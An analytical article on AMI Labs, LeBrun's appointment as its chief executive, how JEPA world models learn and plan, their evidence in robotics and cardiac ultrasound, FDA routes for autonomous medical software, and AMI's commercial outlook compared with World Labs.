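The two men start from the faults that Nabla listed in December 2025: LLMs hallucinate, vary from one run to the next and handle continuous signals poorly. These faults are tolerable in a scribe because a doctor reads the note before signing it. An agentic system that ordered tests or adjusted doses on its own would have nobody checking each step. LeBrun therefore argued in the release that "reliability, determinism, and simulation" now matter as much as skill with language. In an interview for Forbes' *Why Yann LeCun’s Hot New AI Startup Is Targeting Healthcare* (2026), he said he knew which health care problems AI could not yet solve and hoped that world models would help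 with them.

LeCun makes a broader version of the argument. In April 2026 he told an audience in Rhode Island that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. He called this "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In a later interview, which Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* summarises, he applied the point to chronic disease, saying that designing a treatment plan takes an understanding of the patient's physiology as well as medical knowledge. For example, a dose of insulin acts differently after a long walk than after a large meal, and whoever chooses the dose has to foresee the difference.

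The most disputable step is the claim that LLMs can't predict consequences. An LLM asked what may happen to a patient who takes two blood thinners will answer that the patient may bleed, which is a correct prediction. Computer scientists have also used LLMs to construct world models for planning software. LeCun's argument is stronger if he means only that text is a poor basis for predicting how a particular patient's measurements will change after a particular treatment, a claim that experiments can test.

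It is also unclear how much the software is supposed to do alone. Nabla wrote of "safe, autonomous systems" in its release. Offcall's newsletter *What Is a World Model?* introduced a podcast that the emergency doctor Graham Walker recorded with LeBrun and LeCun at a Nabla conference. The newsletter described AI that supports a doctor's judgement without replacing it. In March 2026 Groll and colleagues wrote of combining LLMs with world models under "strong human oversight". Closer supervision by doctors makes the faults of LLMs matter less, which reduces hospitals' need for a different kind of AI.

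### How a JEPA model learns

LeWorldModel, a small system that LeCun helped to design, is a clear example of the method. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026, *LeWorldModel*) trained it on recordings of simulated robots and other moving objects. Each recording contains a series of images and the action taken between each image and the next.

The system has two parts. An encoder turns the current image, oₜ, into a summary, zₜ, which is a list of 192 numbers. A predictor takes that summary and the action, aₜ, and predicts the summary of the next image. The little hat marks a prediction:

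zₜ = encoder(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = predictor(zₜ, aₜ)

The encoder then summarises the image that actually came next, and training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one:

prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

If a summary had only two numbers and the system predicted (3, 5) when the real summary was (4, 7), the loss would be 1² + 2² = 5.

The system could reduce the loss in this formula to zero without learning anything if the encoder gave every image the same summary, say 192 zeros, and the predictor always predicted zeros. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is one of the main difficulties in training a JEPA.

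LeWorldModel prevents it by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Z stands for a batch of summaries, and SIGReg measures how far they are from forming a round, bell-shaped cloud. Identical summaries form a single point, which gets a bad score. Checking the cloud's shape directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the cloud onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether each projection follows a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that the cloud has the right shape if its projection onto every possible line does. The number λ, usually 0.1, sets the weight of the second term.

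Older JEPA systems instead take the summaries that the predictor has to match from a second encoder. This encoder is a slowly updated average of the first, and training never adjusts it directly, so the system has no easy way to make the target simpler. The method works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that theorists have only a limited understanding of why, and LeCun has acknowledged this too.

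SIGReg is better understood but has its own drawback. LeWorldModel did worse than its rivals in the simplest test, moving between two rooms, possibly because such a plain scene has too little variety for its representations to spread across 192 dimensions. The whole system has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip, so outsiders can check these results without much hardware.

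### Planning, and what happens when the model is wrong

A planner encodes the present situation and the goal, then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest score. In LeWorldModel, the score is the squared distance between the predicted final summary and the summary of the goal. There are too many sequences to try them all, so the planner tries a random selection, keeps the best, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats.

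The following example is invented and has nothing to do with medicine. A water tank has a gauge that reads 60, and the target is 70. The reading falls by 1 at each step. According to the planner's model, it rises by 5 for every unit of an additive. The planner has two steps and can add only whole units, so it predicts:

final reading = 60 − 2 + 5 × total dose

cost = (70 − final reading)² + total dose

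The second part of the cost discourages waste. The table gives the planner's predictions and what would actually happen if the additive were twice as strong as the model assumes.

| Total dose | Predicted reading | Predicted cost | Real reading | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 144 | 58 | 144 |
| 1 | 63 | 50 | 68 | 5 |
| 2 | 68 | 6 | 78 | 66 |
| 3 | 73 | 12 | 88 | 327 |

The planner chooses a total dose of 2 because it predicts a reading of 68 and a penalty of 6. The tank ends up at 78, with a penalty of 66, when a dose of 1 would have given a penalty of only 5. The planner's arithmetic is correct but its prediction is wrong, and because the planner is deterministic, it will make the same mistake again if someone resets the tank.

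LeCun wants to build safety constraints into the planning, but a constraint can only rule out plans based on what the model predicts. Suppose a rule forbids any plan that takes the reading above 75. The rule allows the dose of 2 because the model predicts a reading of 68, but the tank's actual reading then goes above 75.

Checking the gauge more often helps. LeWorldModel carries out only the first part of a plan, observes the result and plans again. If the tank's planner splits the dose evenly, it adds one unit, and the gauge reads 69 instead of the predicted 64. The new plan is to add nothing more, and the tank ends at 68, the best result available. If the planner adds both units at once, the gauge reads 79 and the additive can't be removed. The cost function counts only the total dose, not its timing, so it doesn't favour splitting the dose. Medical treatments differ in the same way, since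 doctors can turn off a drip when a patient reacts badly but can't reverse an operation.

A system could also learn from its prediction error. Once the reading has reached 69, it could infer that each unit adds 10 and correct its model. *AdaJEPA* (2026) tests this idea in simulations. In a maze where the rules of movement have changed since training, the unmodified world model predicts wrongly and its plans fail, but they reach the goal again when the model is updated from the latest observations. In another task, pushing objects of unfamiliar shapes, the unmodified model's performance drops substantially, and a single update before each new plan nearly doubles the success rate. The updates slow planning, and in a hospital the system would have to make its first mistake on a patient before it could learn from it.

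Researchers often miss this kind of brittleness because they test models in conditions close to the training data. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, provide software for changing the colours, shapes, weights and friction in a simulation to see whether a model still works. They warn that a system can succeed on standard tests with an inaccurate model of how its surroundings behave. For a medical system, the equivalent of a change in friction might be a patient with kidney failure, whose body clears a drug much more slowly than usual.

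### Deterministic and auditable

Nabla's first promise was "deterministic, auditable decision-making". Its complaint about LLMs is fair, since their answers vary from run to run. The familiar cause is the randomness in how they choose words. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial LLM services still give varying answers at that setting.

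The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer rounded every result to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 would give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, which rounds to 1, for a total of 101. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them, and everything the LLM writes afterwards may change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of graphics chips also matter, and that models which reason at length before answering are especially sensitive.

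Engineers had largely solved this problem before Nabla's announcement. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group no longer affects them. In September, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how to use the method in SGLang, a program for running LLMs. A hospital supplier that needs repeatable answers can therefore get them from an LLM.

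World models aren't automatically deterministic either. Their planners start from random sequences of actions, so two runs can produce different plans unless engineers fix the random numbers in advance. Their predictors run on the same kinds of chips as LLMs and can have the same rounding errors. Engineers can make either technology deterministic with some effort, but as the tank example shows, that guarantees little about the quality of its decisions.

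The promise of auditing is more convincing. Auditing a decision requires finding out afterwards why the system made it. A planner can save the actions it considered, along with the predicted result and score for each. The table for the tank is such a record, and comparing its predicted reading of 68 with the real 78 shows that the model underestimated the additive's effect. An LLM can also give reasons for its choice, but they may not match the calculation that produced it.

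LeWorldModel's predictions, however, consist of 192 unlabeled numbers. Maes and colleagues tested what these numbers contain by training simple programs to read facts from them. In a block-pushing task, the programs recovered the block's position almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99) and its angle less well (0.90). Pictures reconstructed from the numbers showed the general scene correctly but partly lost finer details, such as the angle of a robot's gripper. An auditor of a medical system would want to know whether the numbers had kept facts such as the patient's potassium level, and would need a similar test for every fact that mattered. A system that keeps updating itself, as in *AdaJEPA*, would also have to save a copy of the model as it was at each decision.

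LeWorldModel could also be useful in medicine because a large gap between its predictions and reality can serve as an alarm. When the researchers made objects jump suddenly, the gap rose sharply in all three simulations they tried. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A patient monitor built on this principle might detect an unexpected deterioration, but it would first have to learn which unexpected changes are harmless.

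### Signals from robots and hearts

Nabla also promised better handling of audio, vital signs and images, and the research supports LeBrun and LeCun better on this point. Their best-known evidence comes from V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and AMI's Michael Rabbat helped build at Meta.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of the picture hidden, and it learned to predict summaries of the missing parts. This taught it how things tend to look and move, but not what effects its own actions have. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including the arm's movements.

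Researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In 20 attempts with each object, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place 16 times, and a box 13 times. Octo, a robot system that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded 3 times with the cup and twice with the box. When the task was only to grasp the box, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts.

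The comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video of the predicted future, is the best support for LeCun's decision not to predict pixels. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each movement and never put the cup or the box in the right place. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds, although it evaluated ten times as many possibilities in each round. LeWorldModel can finish a whole plan in under a second, though in simpler simulations.

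In the robot tests, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the arm holding the cup, and tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors build up with each step and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The researchers cut the recordings of the robot arm into four-second clips, but a treatment plan for diabetes covers years, and no photograph can show the model what the patient's condition should be halfway through.

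The most thorough test of JEPA on medical data so far used ultrasound videos of the heart. These are full of speckle, a grainy interference pattern that carries no information about the patient. A system that has to reproduce every pixel must model the speckle too, while a JEPA can ignore it because it is unpredictable. In *EchoJEPA*, Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training two systems with the same design, the same 525,000 videos and the same amount of computing, one to predict pixels and the other to predict summaries.

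They then tested both systems on ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The pixel system was wrong by 8.15 percentage points on average, and the JEPA system by 5.97. In recognising which of 12 standard views a video showed, the pixel system scored 40.4 per cent and the JEPA system 85.5 per cent. This is strong evidence for the JEPA method, because the two systems differed in nothing else.

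The researchers also trained a much larger version on 18 million videos from 300,000 patients. The table compares its average error in ejection fraction, in percentage points, with those of two leading systems of other kinds.

| System | Toronto | Chicago | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPrime | 5.33 | 6.71 | 4.87 |
| PanEcho | 5.43 | 6.52 | 5.10 |
| EchoJEPA, large version | 4.26 | 5.44 | 3.97 |

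EchoJEPA was the most accurate of the three systems everywhere. All three were less accurate in Chicago than in Toronto, where the researchers had trained the last stage, which turns summaries into measurements. EchoJEPA's error was 28 per cent higher in Chicago. On children's hearts, it had an error of 4.32 points without any training on children, smaller than its rivals' errors even after they had been trained on them. Artificial shadows and fading increased EchoJEPA's error by 2.3 per cent on average, compared with 3.7 per cent for PanEcho and 16.8 per cent for EchoPrime. The abstract attributes the 16.8 per cent figure to "competitors", although it applies only to EchoPrime.

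EchoJEPA also learned to recognise the 12 views from very few labelled examples. With 1 per cent of the labels it was right 78.6 per cent of the time, while the best rival reached 42.1 per cent with all of them. Groll and colleagues expect world models to adapt to each of the more than 40 medical specialties and over 130 subspecialties in the United States more easily than LLMs, which need huge amounts of data. EchoJEPA's results make this more plausible, but it needed only a few labels because it had already been trained on 18 million unlabelled videos, and a rare subspecialty may not have that many.

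EchoJEPA is accurate, but it only fills in hidden parts of a video and has no input for an action, so it can't predict how a new drug would affect a heart. That means it isn't a world model in the sense that LeBrun and LeCun need. Munim and colleagues list predicting treatment effects as future work.

### Predicting the effect of a treatment

Few medical systems have taken that next step. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 records. Only 14 of the included studies met their strict definition of a medical world model, which requires a learned model of how a patient or situation changes. Most of the research used previously collected data, covered a single task or had not reached patients. They conclude that it shows early technical feasibility and call for prospective trials in several hospitals.

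*Medical World Model* simulates how a tumour would grow or shrink under different treatments. A model that handles both language and images proposes the treatments, and a second model generates pictures of the tumour that would result. This resembles the division of labour LeBrun has in mind when he says that world models will complement LLMs. But the second model makes its predictions by generating images, which LeCun considers the wrong approach.

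Delphi-2M, another system in the review, complicates the argument further. It is a generative transformer, like LLMs, and was trained on the medical histories of 400,000 people in the UK. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate up to 20 years of a person's health. Its developers also tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it. Forecasting what is likely to happen is easier than comparing treatments, but Delphi-2M shows that technology close to an LLM's can model a patient over time. Researchers are also trying JEPA on this kind of data. *Clin-JEPA* (2026) applies it to hospital records, and *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) adds the effect of actions.

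Hospital records are an unreliable source for learning what treatments do, because doctors choose treatments based on the patient's condition. A robot's operator, by contrast, can move the arm in any direction to see what happens. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death in severely ill patients from 40 to 30 per cent, and doctors give it only to them. If 5 per cent of mildly ill patients die, the records will show 30 per cent of patients dying with the drug and 5 per cent without it. A model that learned only from those totals would predict that the drug raises the risk of death, and a planner using that model would withhold the drug from the patients it could save.

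A model with data on how ill each patient was can correct for this, but doctors often act on things that never reach the record, such as a patient looking grey. Planning makes the problem worse, because the planner searches for the action with the best predicted result and so tends to pick actions whose benefits the model overestimates. Fan and colleagues therefore want evidence about cause and effect, and reliable estimates of uncertainty, before anyone uses such a system to choose between treatments. They also warn that realistic simulations can look plausible without being medically valid, a fault much like hallucination but about the patient's future.

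### Language models in clinical work

LLMs have their own problems, but researchers have tested them far more in practice than medical world models. Nabla's LLM-based scribe has been through a randomised trial, and there is no comparable trial of a medical world model. OpenEvidence's perfect score on MedQA leaves little room for LLMs to improve on exams.

Exam results don't carry over well to conversations with patients. Offcall's newsletter mentions a study in *Nature Medicine* which found that the performance of LLMs collapses when members of the public use them as medical assistants. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts, but a person at home may leave out an important symptom or misunderstand the reply. The study supports LeBrun's caution about letting LLMs act alone. It is weaker support for his remedy, world models, because even a model that predicts the course of a disease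 perfectly might start from the wrong symptoms.

A pilot programme in Utah challenges the argument more directly, because AI there already prescribes medicines autonomously and nothing suggests that it relies on a world model. Owais Durrani, an emergency doctor interviewed by Offcall, regularly sees patients who come to hospital only because they couldn't renew a routine prescription in time. He accepts that the programme addresses a real problem but objects to removing doctors from the decision, since "a refill isn't always just a refill". For example, a patient's kidney function may have worsened since the last prescription. Software could catch that by looking up a recent blood test and applying a fixed rule, without simulating the patient.

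The need for a world model therefore depends on the job. Renewing a prescription mostly requires reliable access to the record, strict rules and a way to refer doubtful cases to a doctor. Adjusting several heart drugs from day to day requires predicting how they will act together in a particular patient. LeBrun's argument is strongest for jobs of the second kind, where a wrong prediction also does the most harm.

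### What "FDA-certifiable" could mean

In its release, Nabla called the agentic AI it hopes to offer "FDA-certifiable", but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not certify medical software. It clears or approves particular products for particular uses, and some software doesn't need its permission.

The first question is whether a product legally counts as a medical device. US law excludes software for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. It also excludes software that advises doctors if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines. Its advice must go to a health professional, and that person must be able to check the reasons for the advice without relying mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on applying these conditions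 in January 2026. It now takes a more relaxed approach to software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, provided that only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Two of the features Nabla has promised would take a product outside this exclusion. Software that analyses heart scans or vital signs fails the first condition, and software that acts without a doctor fails the last. These are also the features that are supposed to make world models valuable in medicine. An agent that books follow-up appointments could probably go on sale without FDA review, but one that read a heart monitor and changed a drug dose would need it.

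A device that needs permission usually takes one of three routes:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. It must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predecessor.
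- **Premarket approval** is for the highest-risk devices. The maker has to provide enough scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which normally includes clinical trials.

Nabla would have trouble finding an equivalent predecessor for an agent that adjusted doses by itself, so it would probably need one of the last two routes. The company would have to define which patients the agent was for, what the agent was allowed to do and when it had to call a doctor, then show that it worked safely within those limits. Neither Nabla nor AMI is known to have applied for permission for such a system.

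None of these routes requires a world model or a deterministic model. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for medical imaging. Repeatable behaviour and a good record of decisions would make testing easier, so Nabla's claim of a "credible regulatory path" has some basis. But the tank's planner has both, and no regulator should let it use the additive until someone has measured the additive's strength.

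Updates raise a further difficulty. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what effect they should have. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again. A yearly retraining on new heart scans fits this arrangement fairly well. A model that adjusts itself to every patient, as *AdaJEPA* does to every new maze, would be much harder to describe and test in advance.

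Being first would also protect Nabla less than the press release implies. If the FDA granted Nabla's agent a De Novo classification, that would create a new category of device. Abridge or Microsoft could then apply through the easier 510(k) route, using Nabla's product as the comparison device.

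## What the appointment says about AMI's commercial plans

Health care is a slow market for a company with no income, because medical software that acts on its own would probably need a regulator's permission and clinical evidence. LeCun still chose the founder of a medical software company to run AMI, perhaps because AMI will put health care first. But LeBrun had also built and sold two companies outside medicine, and LeCun had known him for years. Either fact alone could explain the appointment.

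### Health care first

In January 2026, Forbes concluded from LeBrun's appointment that AMI would have "a significant emphasis on healthcare". Nabla was the first partner AMI had announced, and LeBrun spoke to Forbes during the J.P. Morgan Healthcare conference in San Francisco, where medical companies meet investors. "Healthcare is my baby," he said. The day after the appointment became public, Smith (2025) had similarly taken it as a sign of "deep integration" between AMI and Nabla.

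AMI also has a practical reason to start with Nabla. Doctors already use Nabla's software, and the company's engineers know how to connect new features to hospitals' record systems. In any other industry, AMI would have to reach users and connect to their systems itself, or find another partner that could.

The case weakened in March, when AMI described its plans in more detail. *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (Paul and Rooprai, 2026) lists AMI's near-term target customers as manufacturers, car makers, aerospace companies, biomedical firms and pharmaceutical groups. The last two work in medicine but have little in common with Nabla's customers. A drug company has no use for a scribe, but it might pay to predict how cells will respond to a compound.

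AMI Labs' website lists five fields, with industrial process control first and health care last. The order proves little by itself, but AMI's launch announcement lists no hospital group, drug maker or health insurer among its investors, who include a car maker's fund, two chipmakers and the owners of an aircraft company.

By July, LeBrun was talking mostly about robots. *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports his view that today's robots are often unsafe and follow fixed routines. He was looking for partners in South Korea, partly because of its advanced industries. He mentioned health care to make a point about training, comparing today's medical AI to a doctor with no practical experience.

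The partnership with Nabla is also limited evidence of AMI's commercial plans. Nabla's board reportedly got early access to AMI's models in return for supporting LeBrun's move. If so, AMI may have a medical partner because LeCun wanted to hire LeBrun, and the partnership would not explain why LeCun chose him.

### A founder who can sell to any industry

LeBrun's career before Nabla supports a broader explanation. In his funding announcement, quoted by Capacity, he mentioned his 24 years of building AI products. Those years include his work at VirtuOz and Wit.ai, whose customers came from many industries. At least one investor, the South Korean firm FuturePlay, seems to have valued this experience. Asia Business Daily's *FuturePlay Invests in AI Luminary Yann LeCun's "AMI Labs"* lists the team among FuturePlay's main reasons for investing and introduces LeBrun as the founder who sold Wit.ai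 to Meta. FuturePlay expects AMI's technology to become important in robotics and autonomous systems.

The larger industrial investors suggest the same markets. AMI Labs lists Toyota Ventures, Nvidia, Samsung and Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault, the holding company of the family that controls the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. A company may buy a small stake in a start-up just to follow its progress, without planning to buy anything from it. Toyota and Samsung appear to have gone further, because LeCun said in WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* that AMI would first work with partners such as Toyota and Samsung. He didn't say what they would work on. AMI's later partnership with G42 is also about industry.

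Some investors have also offered to find customers. SBVA, a venture capital firm in Seoul, invested €30 million, about 3 per cent of the round, and promised to act as a "strategic bridge" to Asian industry (SBVA, 2026). LeBrun's search for South Korean partners four months later fits that promise.

LeCun's favourite example of a product is a world model of an aircraft engine. AMI would build it with the manufacturer, which could use it to save fuel, reduce emissions or make the engine more reliable. SiliconANGLE (2026) took him to mean a tool for designing better parts, but such a model could also help run an existing engine. It would take in temperatures and pressures and predict how they would change if the operator reduced the fuel flow.

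AFP reported that researchers hope to model a jet engine, a power plant and a patient's organs in the same way. All three produce a stream of measurements, respond to settings that someone can change, and are dangerous to experiment on, so adjusting a drug dose is much like adjusting a fuel valve. Researchers connected with AMI are already trying to extend JEPA to robotics, finance and driving. The French Tech Journal describes this as a deliberate argument that one framework can cover all these fields, though experiments have yet to confirm it.

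If the argument is right, AMI doesn't have to choose an industry yet. LeCun told Paul and Rooprai that AMI hopes to be the leading supplier of intelligent systems for every kind of use. LeBrun, who has changed industries twice, seems a better fit for that aim than someone who had spent a whole career in cars or aircraft. At Nabla he also learned to sell AI to cautious professionals who must avoid mistakes, which should help him sell to engineers too.

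Everything LeBrun has sold deals with language, the part of AI that LeCun wants to move beyond. Manufacturers will want long tests before they buy a control system, because a poor one may damage their machinery, a more serious risk than annoying some customers with a poor chatbot. LeBrun has no known experience of selling to manufacturers.

LeCun had chosen LeBrun by December 2025, and AMI did not announce its industrial investors until March 2026. Those investors are good evidence of where AMI hopes to find customers, but they can't show that LeCun had those customers in mind when he chose LeBrun.

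### A former colleague

LeCun has given a simpler account. When Handelsblatt's reporters asked him in March to say more about his secretive company, he began with LeBrun (Knees and Holtermann, 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*). He said the two had been colleagues for a while after LeBrun sold a company to Facebook in 2015, and only then mentioned Nabla. The order of two sentences in an interview is weak evidence, but AMI's other appointments follow the same pattern.

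All six of the company's leaders had worked at Meta. Laurent Solly, the chief operating officer, had worked in politics, television and online advertising, and nobody has taken his appointment as a sign that AMI will go into advertising. LeBrun's background in health care could be just as incidental. LeCun had seen him run an engineering team at FAIR and then, as an investor and adviser, watched him build Nabla. Few outside candidates could have given LeCun as much evidence of how they work.

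LeCun knew and trusted many people at FAIR, but most were researchers who had never run a company. He had said he could not be a chief executive himself, so he needed someone who could raise money, hire quickly and deal with customers. LeBrun had done all of this several times. LeCun probably considered only people he had worked with and trusted, and LeBrun's experience as a founder made him the obvious choice among them.

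Health care may have mattered more to LeBrun's decision to accept the job than to AMI's commercial plans. He calls health care his "baby," so he may have found it easier to leave Nabla for a company whose research might improve Nabla's product. That would explain AMI's early partnership with Nabla even if hospitals aren't AMI's main market.

The appointment seems to be better evidence of how LeCun wants AMI to be run than of which customers it will serve first. AMI has most often described customers in industry, but its first practical application could still be in health care, because Nabla is ready to test one.

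### When AMI expects to have a product

In the meantime, AMI has nothing to sell to either group. When the company launched in March, The Next Web wrote that AMI had no product, no revenue and no near-term prospect of either. Hawley (2026) noted in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines* that the company admitted this. LeCun said AMI was not the kind of start-up that has a product after three months and revenue after six.

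Some accounts go further and say that AMI expects no product for about five years. *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, an August 2026 analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, attributes the figure "something like five years" to LeCun. WIRED's launch interview, which is sometimes given as the source, contains no such figure. The closest statement is in AFP's report of the same day, where LeCun said that AMI planned to produce "fairly universal intelligent systems" within three to five years. He meant systems that could do almost any job requiring an intelligent machine, from driving a car to controlling a robot. Someone may have taken the later end of that range as the date of AMI's first product.

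The table gives what AMI's leaders have said about timing during 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | LeBrun | About a year until Nabla can use the first results in its product | Becher |
| March | LeCun | A first year of research and development, and talks with corporate partners within 6 to 12 months | AFP |
| March | LeCun | First models to come out "quickly" | WIRED |
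| March | LeCun | Industrial partnerships to begin in the coming months | Knees and Holtermann |
| March | LeBrun | "A long-term scientific endeavour" | Capacity |
| July | LeCun | Work on the model until the end of the year, and industrial use hoped for in 2027 | FutureSearch, citing the BBC |
| July | LeBrun | No product yet and no launch date | Summary of his interview |
| September | Michael Rabbat | A "research and building phase", with no public product plans | ClawBeat |

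Most of these statements are compatible because they refer to different things. A research model that other scientists can download might come first. Nabla might then test a feature in early 2027, and a factory might try a world model later that year. The universal system would follow between 2029 and 2031. LeBrun's estimate for Nabla and LeCun's hope for industry are both much shorter than five years, but neither man promised a finished product that anyone could buy.

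The statements also became more cautious over the year. LeBrun gave an estimate in February and no date in July. Asked about AMI's plans at the All In conference in September, Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company would talk about them when it was ready. He added by email that it was not giving a timetable (Servan, 2026, *World models : le grand flou sur le business*). The caution may mean that the work is going more slowly than LeBrun and LeCun expected, or only that AMI has become more careful about what it says in public.

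AMI has a good reason to keep quiet. If it announced that it had found a profitable use for world models in, say, chemical plants, OpenAI or Anthropic could put far more people on the same problem. But secrecy has drawbacks. Alex de Vigan runs Physicl, which supplies data to world model companies, but he doesn't know exactly what they do with it. He told TechCrunch he could build more useful data if he knew what they were working on. Outsiders also can't tell whether AMI has chosen a market and is hiding it or hasn't chosen one yet.

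FutureSearch's central estimate is that AMI will release its first public product, model or programming interface in May 2028. It gives an 80 per cent chance that the release falls between March 2027 and January 2031. The range is wide because there is little evidence, and the forecaster admits to believing in LLMs, unlike LeCun. The forecast covers only public releases, so AMI could be earning money well before May 2028 if it gave Nabla a model privately and doctors began using it in 2027.

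AMI can afford to wait. FutureSearch estimates that the first round of $1.03 billion could pay for a team of 30 to 50 people for years. Even if AMI spent $200 million a year, mostly on computing, the money would last about five years. Its actual spending isn't public, and training on large amounts of video could cost much more.

The wait will be harder for LeBrun than for LeCun. LeCun became a partner at the investment firm 224 Ventures in August while remaining AMI's executive chairman, according to a Bloomberg report cited by FutureSearch. FutureSearch considers this only a mild risk because LeBrun already ran the company day to day. But AMI's two most senior leaders now both have substantial commitments elsewhere.

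### How AMI means to earn money

LeCun has described a business that sells to other companies. He told WIRED that outside Meta he could "share the cost of development with other companies". AMI's first partners may therefore pay for research before there is a product, or contribute data and machines for testing. Knees and Holtermann quote him saying he plans to share "selected research advances" with large companies in several industries, but he has not said what those companies would pay.

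Meta could be one of the first customers. LeCun told Paul and Rooprai that he was talking to his former employer about using AMI's technology in its Ray-Ban smart glasses, which he called "probably one of the shorter term potential applications". The glasses have a camera, so an assistant built on a world model could follow what the wearer is doing and warn them before they make a mistake. This would be a consumer product rather than one for hospitals or factories, and it would come about largely because AMI's founders used to work at Meta. Consumers might later use the technology in domestic robots.

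AMI also plans to publish its research and release open-source technology, meaning code that anyone can use and change. It has already released the code for H-JEPA. LeCun explained AMI's openness to WIRED by saying that AI is too powerful for any one private company to control. Openness also has commercial benefits, because it attracts researchers who want to publish, and outsiders may improve AMI's methods for free.

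Giving technology away makes it harder to charge for, but AMI could publish the general method and charge customers to adapt it. In the engine example, any manufacturer could download a basic world model, but predicting how a particular engine behaves would also require that engine's sensor records, which the manufacturer keeps secret. The manufacturer could pay AMI to train a private version on those records, which competitors couldn't reproduce from the open code alone.

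Becher expects AMI to license some of its products. Sacra, a research firm, describes a more detailed plan in which customers could either pay for online access to models running on AMI's computers or run a version of the software themselves, possibly an open-source one, and pay for support and adaptation. Sacra does not attribute this plan to anyone at AMI, so it may be an informed guess. Running the software themselves would suit many of the customers AMI has in mind, since a factory can't let a machine wait for a slow internet connection and a hospital may not want patient data to leave its own computers.

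Adapting a model to each customer takes a lot of skilled work, and a small company could serve only a few customers that way. LeBrun faced this problem at VirtuOz, which built its agents for one large company at a time, while Wit.ai grew much faster by letting programmers set up the service themselves. LeCun hopes that AMI will eventually have a "universal world model" that works in any industry. That would let AMI grow as Wit.ai did, but it would need paying customers, and most developers who used Wit.ai presumably paid little or nothing.

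### World Labs' earlier start

World Labs, an American company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has brought a product to market faster. It launched its first product, Marble, in November 2025. In January 2026 it added an interface that lets other companies' software use its models, and in February Autodesk, which makes design software, invested $200 million, according to Metavert's *World Labs vs Ami Labs*. Marble's prices and instructions are public, so a customer can start using it without negotiating a partnership.

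The two companies' technologies partly explain the difference. World Labs' system turns a picture or a written description into a three-dimensional scene, according to VentureBeat. A game designer can explore the scene, export it, and try again if part of it looks wrong. A JEPA model produces a list of numbers that a customer can't interpret. To be useful, it needs planning software and usually a machine to control, and a wrong prediction could break the machine. World Labs could therefore sell an imperfect model much sooner than AMI can.

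Selling early also teaches a company how people use its product. Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data* argues that companies that combine good research with data from real use will advance fastest, and that World Labs has given developers something to build on while AMI has no comparable product. AMI can learn from Nabla, Toyota and Samsung, but a few chosen partners will probably show it fewer unexpected uses than an open market would. But an early product can pull a company towards whatever sells first. In September, ten months after Marble's launch, Servan still considered it closer to a demonstration than a finished product.

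AMI is also younger than World Labs, which was founded in 2024 and took between one and two years to launch Marble. AMI will be a year old on 15 December 2026, so if it reaches industrial use in 2027, as LeCun hopes, it will have taken about as long.

On 28 September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, where Li will become chief scientist. The companies expect to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approve. World Labs said it needed to expand its work and reach and get closer to the hardware. It did not give a price or say how much Marble had earned, so it is impossible to tell whether the product was a commercial success that AMD wanted or a modest business that could not pay for the next stage of research.

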